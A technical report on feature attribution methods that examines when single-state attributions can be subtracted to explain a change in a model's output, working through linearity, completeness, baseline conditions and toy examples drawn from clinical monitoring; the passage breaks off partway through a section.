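# Linearity and completeness in feature attribution: when explanations of single model states can be subtracted to explain a change

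## Attributions, model states and the change between two states

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its contribution to that output. For example, if a hospital model estimates that a patient has a 50% risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an attribution method scores how much heart rate, blood pressure and every other input feature contributed to that estimate. The vector of these scores is called the attribution.

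People who work with such models often care more about a change in output than about a single output. For example, a risk may have fallen from 90% to 50% in an hour, or a retrained model may return 60% on a chart for which the old version returned 30%. If both outputs already have attributions, the quickest way to explain the change is to subtract one attribution from the other. Whether the difference is meaningful depends on two properties of the attribution method, linearity and completeness, and on some easily overlooked conditions on baselines and inputs.

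### Scores and baselines

Researchers use the word "attribution" for several activities. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, from data attribution, which scores training examples, and component attribution, which scores neurons or layers inside the model. This report is about subtracting feature attributions. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as the decomposition of a single prediction into per-feature contributions, and distinguishes it from causal analysis. For example, a high score for blood pressure does not mean that a drug that changes the patient's blood pressure would change the risk by the same amount.

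*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. For a model f, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x), relative to x′. The baseline is a reference input that stands for absent features. The paper uses one because people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. An image classifier has no input value that means a pixel is absent, so the analyst supplies a stand-in, usually a black image.

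Other types of data need different baselines. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses all zeros for images of handwritten digits and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA. As a rule of thumb, it suggests asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Some methods use a set of inputs as the baseline and average over them.

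When a model only adds up its features' contributions, nobody disputes the scores. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ with input (2, 1) and a zero baseline, x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets 2. When features interact, more than one split is defensible. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a zero baseline, where the output is 1. Their own method credits all of it to x₁, the smaller value, while a method based on Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint payoff, gives each feature half. They concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

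SHAP is one of the three methods that matter most for deciding when explanations can be subtracted. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. Because that change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

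Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, measures how sensitive the output is to each feature as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. A feature's score is the average of this sensitivity along the line, multiplied by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs a neural network on the actual input and on the baseline (which they call the reference) and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards through the layers to divide the difference in output among the input features.

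### Two states, and two kinds of pair

A model state is a model together with its input. A single-state attribution explains the output of one state without reference to any other. A change attribution divides the difference between two states' outputs among the features.

In practice, two model states can differ in the input, the model or both. In monitoring, the model stays the same while the input changes from one time step to the next. In an update, a new version of the model replaces the old one and is given the same input. Both change when a hospital installs a new version overnight and compares a patient's risk this morning with the risk last night.

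Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) argue for explaining a monitoring change separately in *Delta-XAI*, a framework for explaining changes in the outputs of models that read a live stream of data. In their example, a patient's sepsis risk is 50%. The patient is improving if the risk was 90% before, but may be deteriorating badly if it was 10%. A single-state attribution explains why the risk is 50% rather than the model's output on the baseline. The clinician wants to know why it is 50% rather than the earlier 90% or 10%, but the calculation doesn't use the earlier output.

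Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a patient whose risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. The doctor asks what drove the recovery, but an attribution of the 70% still highlights whatever made the risk high, since 70% is high. In another of their scenarios, no new measurement arrives at the last step, and the software fills the gaps by repeating old values. Models tend to rely on recent inputs, so a single-state attribution gives credit to the repeated values. Both scenarios are illustrative drawings, not real output from any method, but the argument doesn't depend on an experiment. Datacenter operators face the same ambiguity, as Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*. An anomaly score of 0.80 can belong to a fault that is getting worse, one that is stable and already under investigation, or one that is clearing up.

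A few months earlier, the same group had tried a narrower approach in *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), which compares the model's output with and without the newest measurements and divides the difference among those measurements alone. This is fast and suits a nurse who has just entered a blood result. But it gives no score to older readings whose effect changes with time, or to the reading that drops out of the model's window as a new one comes in.

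Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, argue that inspecting one model shows what it relies on now but not what an update changed. For versions A and B of a model and one input x, they define the change attribution as φ_B(x) − φ_A(x), where φ stands for the attribution scores, using the same baseline and output class for both versions. They applied this to 45 pairs of small classifiers. Their scores come from occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Occlusion scores need not add up to the output, so their differences need not add up to the change in output. Hemmat and Fatemi report the gap between the two as a diagnostic.

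A model update can matter as much as a change in a patient's condition. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which three successive versions of a language model correctly recommend calling for urgent medical help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. These figures describe behaviour over many inputs, whereas a model state has one input and one output. An attribution could help explain a single case in which the newest version went wrong, but it would not by itself explain the fall to 20%.

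### The difference function

Kim and colleagues begin by claiming that attributions of isolated outputs cannot, in general, explain the difference between those outputs. Feeding the model the difference between the two inputs does not work because the model is nonlinear. Most attribution algorithms are also nonlinear, so subtracting one attribution from the other does not work either.

Their evidence that subtraction fails comes from a test of Dynamask, a method that learns a mask over a time series to mark the important points. They removed the 50 highest-scoring points one by one and added up how much the predicted change moved at each removal. A good explanation should produce a large total. On intensive-care records, the total was 0.14 thousandths of probability for the subtracted Dynamask scores and 11.72, about eighty times as much, when they ran Dynamask on the change directly. But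 a mask marks importance and does not divide an output into shares, so there was little reason to expect the difference between two masks to mean much. The result does not apply to methods whose scores are shares of an output.

Their general remedy is to build a new function whose output is the change, and to explain that. Suppose the model reads a window of the W most recent time steps, with D features at each. For an earlier step T₁ and a later step T₂, the difference function g takes every observation that falls in either window and returns

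g = f(window ending at T₂) − f(window ending at T₁).

An ordinary attribution method can now treat g as the model. In the intensive-care data, W is 48 hours and D is 32 features, so for two consecutive hours g reads 49 hours of data and the attribution has 1,568 scores, one for each feature at each hour. The paper requires T₂ − T₁ to be smaller than W so that the windows overlap, because, it argues, windows with nothing in common give no shared context for an explanation. For two model versions the difference function is simpler, g(x) = f_B(x) − f_A(x), because both versions read the same x.

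When a model returns probabilities for several classes, f must be the probability of the same class in both states. By default, Kim and colleagues pick the class whose probability rises most between the two steps. Because that choice depends on the pair of steps, anyone who wants to store attributions for later use must store them for every class that might be picked.

Of the 14 methods that Kim and colleagues adapted, ten could be run on g unchanged, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Dynamask. In the code released by the company AITRICS, g is a wrapper around the model, and the explainer runs on it as it would on any other model. The other four methods needed adjustments. For example, the scores from GradSHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP, no longer summed correctly on g, so the team ran it on f twice with a shared baseline and subtracted one set of scores from the other.

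The drawback is that every pair has its own g, so an attribution for one pair cannot be reused for another. With a 48-hour window, each new hour forms a valid pair with up to 47 earlier hours, and explaining all of those changes takes up to 47 runs. Subtraction, where it is legitimate, would need only one new run per hour. It saves much less for a monitor that compares only neighbouring hours, because either method then needs one run per hour, although each evaluation of g calls the model twice.

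How much the extra computation matters depends on the setting. Rajkumar and colleagues monitor datacenter sensors with a method that Kim and colleagues built from Integrated Gradients specifically for pairs of windows. Each new explanation takes 260 gradient computations, so their controller computes one only at some time steps and otherwise shows an old one, labelled as old. In a simulated 48-hour stream, it computed a new explanation at about 8% of time steps for temperature and 5% for power.

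### The claim that scores can be reused

Having built g, Kim and colleagues describe a special case in which nobody needs it. If the attribution method is linear, they write, the change attribution is just a difference of single-state attributions:

φ(T₁ → T₂) = φ(T₂) − φ(T₁).

Linearity means that the attribution of a weighted sum of models equals the same weighted sum of their attributions, provided the input and baseline are fixed. This allows the scores for one time step to be reused for every pair of time steps that includes it.

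They then add a second property, completeness, which a method has if its scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. They state a theorem that the subtracted scores sum exactly to the change in the output if the method is both linear and complete and the baseline is fixed. They call this online completeness; a plainer name is the sum-to-difference guarantee. They list "SHAP variants", Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as examples of suitable methods.

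That list is the source of the claim. It appears in a subordinate clause, with a citation for each method but no check of either property. "SHAP variants" covers several algorithms that replace absent features in different ways, including GradSHAP, which needed the workaround. The fixed baseline is stated in the theorem but not in the sentence about reuse.

Kim and colleagues published the paper in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Only the address of the code differs from the November 2025 abstract. Their conference slides still include the reuse claim, but the examples are now "SHAP and Integrated Gradients", without DeepLIFT. A slide has room for few names, so the omission is weak evidence that they changed their minds about DeepLIFT.

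The rule is stated for two time steps of one model. Hemmat and Fatemi perform the corresponding subtraction for two model versions, and the conditions need testing there as well. Between time steps, observations move through the window while the function stays the same, whereas two model versions apply different functions to the same observations.

### A small example

A toy model lets readers check these claims by hand. The model takes two consecutive values from a series of measurements, the older a and the newer b, and returns f(a, b) = ab + b. The series is 1, 3, 2, and the baseline is zero for both inputs.

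| Model state | a (older) | b (newer) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 | 3 | 1 × 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Later | 3 | 2 | 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 |

The output rises by 2. Writing the three measurements as x₁, x₂ and x₃, the difference function is

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂x₃ + x₃) − (x₁x₂ + x₂),

and at 1, 3, 2 it returns 8 − 6 = 2. On the all-zero baseline f returns 0, and so does g.

The 1 is only in the earlier window, the 2 is only in the later one, and the 3 is in both but moves from position b to position a. Subtracting scores position by position would pair the 1 with the 3 and the 3 with the 2, which are different measurements. Rajkumar and colleagues warn of the same mistake in their sensor data and match the two sets of scores by observation time before subtracting. A change attribution for the toy model therefore has three scores, one for each measurement, which add up to 2 if the sum-to-difference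 guarantee holds.

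## When linearity lets two attributions be subtracted

An analyst can get the toy model's three scores by running an attribution method on g, or by running it on f once for each window and subtracting the results. Both approaches are guaranteed to give the same scores if the method is linear and also meets some easily missed conditions, which matter because the two windows hold different measurements.

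### What linearity means

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, define the property exactly. Write φ(F, x, x′) for the attribution of a model F at input x with baseline x′. A method is linear if, for any models F and G and any numbers α and β,

φ(αF + βG, x, x′) = αφ(F, x, x′) + βφ(G, x, x′).

All three terms use the same x and x′. For example, if a hospital averages the outputs of two sepsis models, a linear method gives each feature the average of its two scores.

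The definition also requires that a method able to explain F and G can explain αF + βG. Some methods don't meet this requirement. FIT, one of the four methods that Kim and colleagues had to adjust, measures the distance between the model's predicted probability distributions with and without the real observations. But g is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative, so this distance has no meaning for it.

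Additivity, φ(F + G) = φ(F) + φ(G), is linearity without the weights, and it is enough for subtraction. Since F is the sum of F − G and G, additivity gives φ(F) = φ(F − G) + φ(G), so φ(F − G) = φ(F) − φ(G). Additivity also covers fractional weights. For example, F is the sum of two copies of F/2, so φ(F/2) is half of φ(F). Full linearity adds only irrational weights, which are never needed to compare two model states.

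Linearity is a property of the attribution method, not of the model. The toy model multiplies its inputs, so it is not linear in them, but a linear method can still explain it. The model's nonlinearity is a good reason not to subtract the inputs and feed the result to f, but it doesn't rule out subtracting the scores.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines "linear" more narrowly. Its definition covers only models without interactions, which have the form f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). It requires each feature's score to equal the score the method would give if it explained that feature's function alone.

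A method can meet this definition and still produce scores that can't be subtracted to explain a change. One such method gives each feature the effect it has alone, then gives the whole interaction effect to the feature with the larger effect alone. With a = 1, b = 3 and a zero baseline, the toy model ab + b gets scores of 0 for a and 6 for b, and a second model, ab + 5a, gets 8 and 0. Linearity would require scores of 8 and 6 for the sum of the two models, but the method gives 11 and 3 because a has the larger effect alone in the sum and so receives both interaction effects.

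Implementation invariance does not guarantee linearity. A method is implementation invariant if two models that compute the same function always get the same attributions, even if they are implemented differently. Integrated Gradients has this property and is also linear. Taking the absolute value of every Integrated Gradients score preserves implementation invariance but breaks linearity, because scores of 3 and −3 add up to 0 while their absolute values add up to 6. Kim and colleagues take absolute values before ranking observations in their benchmark. This is harmless for a ranking, but anyone who stores scores for later subtraction has to keep the signs. Rescaling each attribution so that its scores add up to 100% also makes subtraction invalid, since the two states then have different units.

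Implementation invariance still matters somewhat for reuse. The difference function g is usually a wrapper around two runs of a network, but many other programs could compute the same change. If a method's scores depend on how a function is implemented, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed for DeepLIFT, it may give different scores for different implementations of g.

### Two versions of a model

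When two versions f_A and f_B read the same input with the same baseline, the proof takes one line. Set α = 1 and β = −1 in the definition:

φ(f_B − f_A, x, x′) = φ(f_B, x, x′) − φ(f_A, x, x′).

The left side is the attribution of the difference function, and the right side is the subtraction that Hemmat and Fatemi perform. Their occlusion scores satisfy the equation, even though they need not add up to the change in output. Each score is a drop in output, and the difference between the two versions' drops equals the drop from applying occlusion to f_B − f_A.

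With a zero baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both split a product of two inputs equally. For the toy model ab + b, both methods therefore assign half of ab to a, and the other half plus all of b to b. On the earlier window, where a = 1 and b = 3, the scores are 1.5 for a and 4.5 for b. If a retrained version returns 2ab + b, its scores are 3 and 6, so each score rises by 1.5. Attributing the difference function, ab, directly gives the same result, since ab equals 3 and splits into 1.5 and 1.5.

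This proof doesn't cover an update that adds a new input, such as a blood test that the old version didn't use. The two versions then have different inputs, so the same problem arises as with time steps.

### Two time steps

Linearity applies to different models at the same input. Comparing two time steps involves one model and two inputs, which the definition does not directly cover. To apply it, the analyst has to rewrite both states as functions of the same input.

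The union window does this. It contains every observation that falls in either window. Let F₁ take the whole union window and return f of the earlier part, and let F₂ take the same union window and return f of the later part. Each function reads some observations and ignores others. The difference function g is F₂ − F₁, and linearity gives

φ(g, u, u′) = φ(F₂, u, u′) − φ(F₁, u, u′),

where u is the set of observations in the union window and u′ is its baseline.

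However, a monitor that explains each hour as it arrives stores attributions of f on one window at a time, not attributions of F₁ and F₂ on the union window. Kim and colleagues do not prove that the two are interchangeable; their theorem about subtraction concerns only the sum of the scores. The stored attributions can be used instead if the method handles ignored features properly and the baselines match.

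**Unused features must score zero.** F₂ does not use the observations that have dropped out of the later window, so φ(F₂) must assign them zero, which the null-feature property guarantees. The decomposition in Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes this without stating it. It gives the newest observations their later scores, with nothing subtracted, and the oldest their earlier scores with the sign reversed. Conditional Shapley values, which estimate absent features from the ones present, can violate the property by assigning a nonzero score to an unused observation when that observation is correlated with one the model uses.

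**Including an ignored feature must not change the other features' scores.** Giving the ignored feature a score of zero does not guarantee this, so game theorists treat it as a separate condition, called Null Player Out. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) illustrates the difference with a rule that uses the Shapley value when the number of players is odd and the Banzhaf value when it is even. The Banzhaf value averages a player's effect over all combinations of the other players, weighted equally.

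For a model that multiplies three readings, all equal to 1, with a zero baseline, that rule uses the Shapley value because there are three features, and each reading gets 1/3. If the window gains a fourth reading that the model ignores, the rule switches to the Banzhaf value. Each relevant reading has an effect only when the other two are present, which happens in a quarter of the combinations of the other readings, so its score drops to 1/4. The ignored reading correctly gets zero, and the rule is linear for any fixed number of features, but the stored scores of 1/3 are wrong for the four-reading window.

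The ordinary Shapley value doesn't have this problem. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) lists among the value's basic properties that removing a player who contributes nothing leaves all other scores unchanged. Integrated Gradients doesn't have the problem either, because an ignored observation doesn't affect how sensitive the output is to the others, and the others still move along the same straight line from baseline to input.

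**The baselines must agree where the windows overlap.** The union window needs one baseline that matches the stored baseline on each of the two windows. An all-zero baseline works, as does one that uses a patient population's average heart rate at every hour. A baseline with a different value for each position in the window usually does not. Suppose the toy model's baseline is 0 for the older reading and 1 for the newer one. The measurement 3 is the newer reading in the earlier window and the older reading in the later window, so its baseline would have to be both 1 and 0.

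GradSHAP failed on g because of a mismatch of this kind. Kim and colleagues found that its baseline depended on which of the two windows was active, so their workaround needed a shared baseline. When the baseline is a set of windows, each of them has to extend to the union window in a way that fits both of the windows being compared.

The attributions must also not depend on how the features are numbered, because an observation changes position as the window moves. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all meet this requirement.

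Under these conditions, both methods give the same result for the toy model. The first two score columns below are the stored attributions, with a zero for the measurement each window leaves out.

| Measurement | Earlier window | Later window | Later minus earlier | Attribution of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | +5 | +5 |

The last column comes from g itself, which is x₂x₃ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₂. The product x₂x₃ is 6 and contributes 3 each to the attributions of the second and third measurements. The term −x₁x₂ is −3 and contributes −1.5 each to the first and second. The remaining terms, x₃ and −x₂, add 2 to the third attribution and subtract 3 from the second. The totals are −1.5, −1.5 and 5.

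The measurement 3 scores −1.5 although its value never changed. It contributed 4.5 as the newest reading and contributes 3 as the older one, because the model treats the reading differently once it is an hour old. The score may seem odd to a user who expects an unchanged reading to have no part in the change.

Subtracting by position instead would give 1.5 for the older slot and 0.5 for the newer. These also add up to 2, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. They measure how much more each slot contributes now than it did before.

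The argument does not require the windows to overlap, although Kim and colleagues consider only overlapping pairs. When the windows don't overlap, the change attribution is the later scores followed by the earlier scores with their signs reversed. The argument also covers a change of model and input together, where F₂ applies the new version of the model to the later window and F₁ applies the old version to the earlier one.

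### The same output class

Both stored attributions must explain the same output class. The default class depends on the pair being compared, so a monitor may need to store scores for every class.

With two classes, one set of scores is enough. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the function for one class is 1 minus the function for the other. A linear method with the null-feature property gives every feature of a constant function a score of zero, so the scores for the two classes differ only in sign. Both intensive-care tasks in the Delta-XAI experiments have two classes. The experiments also include a dataset of human movements, such as walking and falling, with seven classes. A monitor for that dataset needs six sets, because the scores for the seventh class are minus the sum of the others.

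This shortcut works only for probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines the output as a class's raw score, before the model converts it to a probability. Raw scores need not add up to a constant, so a model with one score per class needs a separate set of attributions for each class, even when there are only two classes.

Kim and colleagues also let a user compare the class the model predicts at one step with a different class it predicts at another. The subtracted attributions still match the attribution of the corresponding difference function, but they explain the gap between two different probabilities rather than a change in either one.

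### Fewer runs, and changes that add up

A set of 100 model states has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Running a method on the difference function for every pair takes 4,950 attributions, whereas subtraction takes 100, one per state. If the states are 48-hour windows starting an hour apart and only overlapping pairs are compared, 3,572 pairs remain, and subtraction still takes 100 attributions. With several classes, both counts are multiplied by the number of classes the monitor covers.

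Subtracted attributions also chain. The change from state 1 to state 2, plus the change from state 2 to state 3, equals the change from state 1 to state 3, feature by feature:

(φ₂ − φ₁) + (φ₃ − φ₂) = φ₃ − φ₁.

Suppose the next measurement in the toy series is 4. The model now reads 2 and 4 and returns 12, with scores of 4 and 8. For the change from the second state to the third, the measurements 3, 2 and 4 score −3, −1 and +8. Adding these to the scores for the previous step gives −1.5, −4.5, +4 and +8 for the measurements 1, 3, 2 and 4, the same result as subtracting the first state's scores from the third's. A nurse could therefore add up the hourly explanations to get the explanation for a whole shift.

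Chaining is arithmetic, so it holds for any stored scores, even meaningless ones. If linearity and the other conditions hold, each link in the chain is also the attribution of its own difference function.

With some good methods for explaining changes, the attributions for two successive changes do not add up to those for the overall change. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) gives a method for explaining why an output changed for one unit, such as a person, when both the inputs and the model may have changed. The method treats the model as one more possible cause. It starts from the old state, switches the causes to their new values one at a time, and averages each cause's effect over every possible order.

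For a model that multiplies a single input x by a coefficient β, the input's share under this split is the average of the two coefficients times the change in x, and the model's share is the average of the two inputs times the change in β. Suppose a hospital updates β from 1 to 3 and later rolls it back to 1, while x rises from 1 to 2 to 3. The output goes from 1 to 6 to 3.

| Comparison | Credit to the input | Credit to the model | Change in output |
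|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| State 2 to state 3 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Sum of the two steps | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| State 1 to state 3 directly | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The direct comparison gives the model no credit, which is easy to defend because the model is the same at the end as at the start. Budhathoki and colleagues explicitly require that a cause that did not change get zero. Attributing the two steps separately assigns the model −2, because the input was larger when the hospital rolled the update back than when it installed it.

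No method can have both advantages if its scores add up to the change. For example, suppose a model returns ab and its inputs (a, b) change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If a changes first, the output stays at 0, so a gets no credit. When b then changes, the output rises to 1, and b gets all the credit because a did not change in that step. If b changes first, a gets all the credit. A method that chains would have to give both answers for the same pair of states.

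The approach of Budhathoki and colleagues can separate how much of a change came from the model and how much from the patient, which subtraction can't do. But it is of little use for explaining a model update on a fixed input, because it attributes the whole change to the model and none to the features. It also needs a new calculation for each pair. The number of evaluations roughly doubles with every added input, and Budhathoki and colleagues use sampling beyond about 30 inputs.

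### Learned masks

Kim and colleagues' experimental case against subtraction depends on Dynamask, which scored 0.14 with subtraction and 11.72 when run on g. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The score, called the cumulative prediction difference, adds up the absolute changes in g over the 50 removals, so it depends only on which observations rank first. The test replaces each removed value with the feature's previous value, because a zero would create a patient record unlike any real one.

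A separate measure correlates the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the movements for the 50 highest-ranked and the 50 lowest-ranked observations. The correlation was −0.19 for subtraction, 0.04 for running Dynamask directly on g, and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients on g. Running Dynamask on g produced a much better ranking than subtraction did, but the sizes of its scores were still almost uncorrelated with the sizes of the movements.

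Masks are poorly suited to subtraction because they come from an optimisation, which searches for a small set of observations that preserves the model's output. Each entry in a mask lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the model's output cannot double an entry already near 1. In this test the two time steps were only an hour apart, so the two masks probably marked many of the same observations. Subtraction would cancel those and leave mostly accidental differences between the two searches.

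On the same benchmark, GradSHAP scores computed by subtraction with a shared baseline reached a cumulative prediction difference of 13.73, compared with 13.42 for Integrated Gradients and 13.58 for DeepLIFT, which both ran directly on g. Subtraction did not visibly worsen the result for GradSHAP, which suggests that Dynamask's problem comes from its masks.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces another mask-learning method and proves that it is neither linear nor complete. The method scores a language model's internal components, not its input features, but the reasons also apply to methods that score input features. At each training step, it draws a random budget k and builds a soft mask whose entries sum to k, with larger entries for higher-scoring components. Each entry sets the fraction of a component's activity to keep, and the method replaces the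 rest with activity from a different input. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the damage to the output.

This mask depends only on how the scores compare with one another. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, so the scores have no fixed total and completeness fails. For linearity, Arora and colleagues use the narrow definition from Bilodeau and colleagues, which requires each component's score in a model without interactions to equal the score it would get in a model containing only that component. With a single component, the budget alone determines the mask, so there is nothing to learn and the score stays at zero. Every score in a model without interactions would therefore have to be zero.

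That proof compares a run on many components with a run on one, so it doesn't establish whether the method is linear when the set of components stays the same, which is the sense that matters for two model versions. Another of their derivations shows that the method is not linear in this sense. With the optimiser Adam at its usual settings, the first update depends almost entirely on the gradient's direction, not its size. Doubling the loss therefore leaves the update almost unchanged, whereas a linear method's scores would double.

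With plain gradient descent, the expected first update is linear in the loss. It is roughly a weighted form of Integrated Gradients minus the average over all components. A method like this would be good enough for comparing two versions, but it would fail for two time steps even though it is linear. Because the average is subtracted, a component with no effect generally gets a nonzero score, and adding more such components shifts all the scores.

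### LIME

LIME is a widely used method that approximates a complicated model with a linear one around a single input. It generates altered copies of the input and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits the linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the fitted coefficients as the scores.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the version for tables of numbers. It divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and the fitted model sees only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the original. Without a penalty on large coefficients, the fit has the solution

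β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy,

where Z records which bins each copy shares with the original, W holds the weights, and y holds the model's outputs on the copies. The model enters only through y. If two model versions read the same altered copies, the coefficients for f_B − f_A are therefore exactly the difference between the two sets of coefficients. LIME's default penalty, which shrinks the coefficients slightly, adds a constant matrix inside the inverse and doesn't affect the argument.

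If each version gets its own random copies, the equality is only approximate. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients approach a fixed value as the number of copies grows, and that this value is additive in the model. The default is 5,000 copies. But explaining a small change in output means subtracting two larger quantities, each with its own sampling error, so noise that is tolerable in a single explanation can obscure the difference. Using the same copies for both versions avoids this.

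LIME can also select a subset of features before the fit, an option that Garreau and von Luxburg leave out of their analysis. This selection breaks linearity because it depends on the model. Suppose LIME keeps only the larger of two coefficients. Version A has coefficients 1 and 2, which become 0 and 2, and version B has coefficients 3 and 2, which become 3 and 0. Subtracting A from B then gives 3 and −2, but the difference function has coefficients 2 and 0. Subtracting two lists that show only the top few features causes the same error.

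Adding time steps to the window may also change LIME's scores, even if the model ignores the added steps. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and their formulas imply that such features leave the other coefficients unchanged as long as the bandwidth stays the same. The bandwidth controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as it differs from the original in more bins. By default, LIME sets it to √(0.75d), where d is the number of features, so a longer window increases the bandwidth.

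Adding an hour to a 48-hour window with 32 features per hour reduces the penalty for each differing bin by about 2%. Going from two inputs to three in the toy model reduces it by a third. The bandwidth doesn't affect the scores of a model that is linear in its inputs, but it can matter when features interact. Garreau and von Luxburg found cases where changing it reversed the sign of a coefficient. An analyst who wants to reuse LIME scores across time steps should set the bandwidth by hand, turn off feature selection, and draw the altered copies once for the whole union window.

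## When completeness makes the differences sum to the change

The toy model's three scores, −1.5, −1.5 and 5, add up to 2, which is how much the output rose. This match requires completeness. Linearity does not guarantee it, because subtracted scores can match the attribution of the difference function g and still add up to the wrong total.

### What completeness means

An attribution method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline:

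φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

On the toy model's earlier window, the scores 1.5 and 4.5 add up to 6. The model outputs 6 on that window and 0 on the all-zero baseline, so the equation holds.

The literature has several names for this property. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness, and Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta, where delta is the gap between the actual output and the output on the reference input. Game theorists call it efficiency when they discuss Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. They write it as

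f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

where φ₀, the base value, is the output they would expect from the model if they knew none of the features. Moving φ₀ to the left side gives the equation above.

The same condition also applies directly to a change between two inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) studies known formulas, not trained models. In one example, a firm's spending on a foreign part is the amount it buys, times the unit price, times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each input's change by the formula's sensitivity to that input at the new values explains more than this rise. It assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, for a total of 130.5. If the firm used these figures to assign responsibility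 to its departments, it would assign about 50% more than the actual increase.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that no method can satisfy the null-feature property if its scores must add up to f(x) itself, with no baseline. The proof uses a constant model, such as one that returns a risk of 0.3 for every patient. No feature affects the output, so every score must be zero, but the scores would have to add up to 0.3. With a baseline, they only have to add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's, which is zero because both are 0.3.

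Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that completeness and the null-feature property together determine the scores for any model that uses a single feature. That feature gets f(x) − f(x′), and the others get zero. Methods with both properties can therefore disagree only about models that use more than one feature.

### The decomposition theorem

Kim and colleagues apply completeness to two overlapping windows of W time steps, one ending at T₁ and the other at T₂. Let S(t | T) be the total score of all the observations made at time t when the method explains the window that ends at T. The theorem divides the change in output into three sums:

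f(later window) − f(earlier window) =
Σ S(t | T₂) over the newest time steps
+ Σ [S(t | T₂) − S(t | T₁)] over the shared time steps
− Σ S(t | T₁) over the oldest time steps.

| Observations | Time steps | What they add to the change | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest, in the later window only | T₁ + 1 to T₂ | Their later scores | +5 |
| Shared by both windows | T₂ − W + 1 to T₁ | Later scores minus earlier scores | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 |
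| Oldest, in the earlier window only | T₁ − W + 1 to T₂ − W | Their earlier scores with the sign reversed | −1.5 |

The sizes of the groups depend on how far apart the windows are. Moving the intensive-care model's 48-hour window forward one hour gives 32 scores for new readings, 1,504 for shared readings and 32 for readings that drop out. Kim and colleagues also compare windows 24 hours apart, where each group has 768 scores.

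The proof takes three lines. Completeness holds for each window separately, with the same baseline X′:

sum of later scores = f(later window) − f(X′)

sum of earlier scores = f(earlier window) − f(X′).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes f(X′) and leaves the change in output. The last step sorts the scores by time into the three groups.

The theorem assumes the method is both linear and complete, but the published proof does not use linearity. For any complete method, the differences in scores sum exactly to the change, even if they do not match the method's explanation of g.

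The sum also requires less of the baseline than reuse does, only that the model's output on it be the same for both windows. Reuse fails if the toy model's baseline is 0 for the older reading and 1 for the newer one. f returns 1 on that baseline, and the Shapley values are 2 and 3 for the earlier window and 4.5 and 2.5 for the later one. Matched by measurement, the differences are −2, +1.5 and +2.5, which still add up to 2, the change in output. But this baseline changes the score of the measurement 3 from −1.5 to +1.5, so a user would draw the opposite conclusion about it.

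### What linearity adds

Under the conditions in the previous section, linearity makes each subtracted score match the method's own explanation of the change. One rule from that section gives each interaction effect to the feature with the larger effect on its own. This rule is complete but not linear, so it shows what can happen when the scores don't match. With more than two features, we apply the rule to each pair's interaction and compare the absolute values of the features' individual effects.

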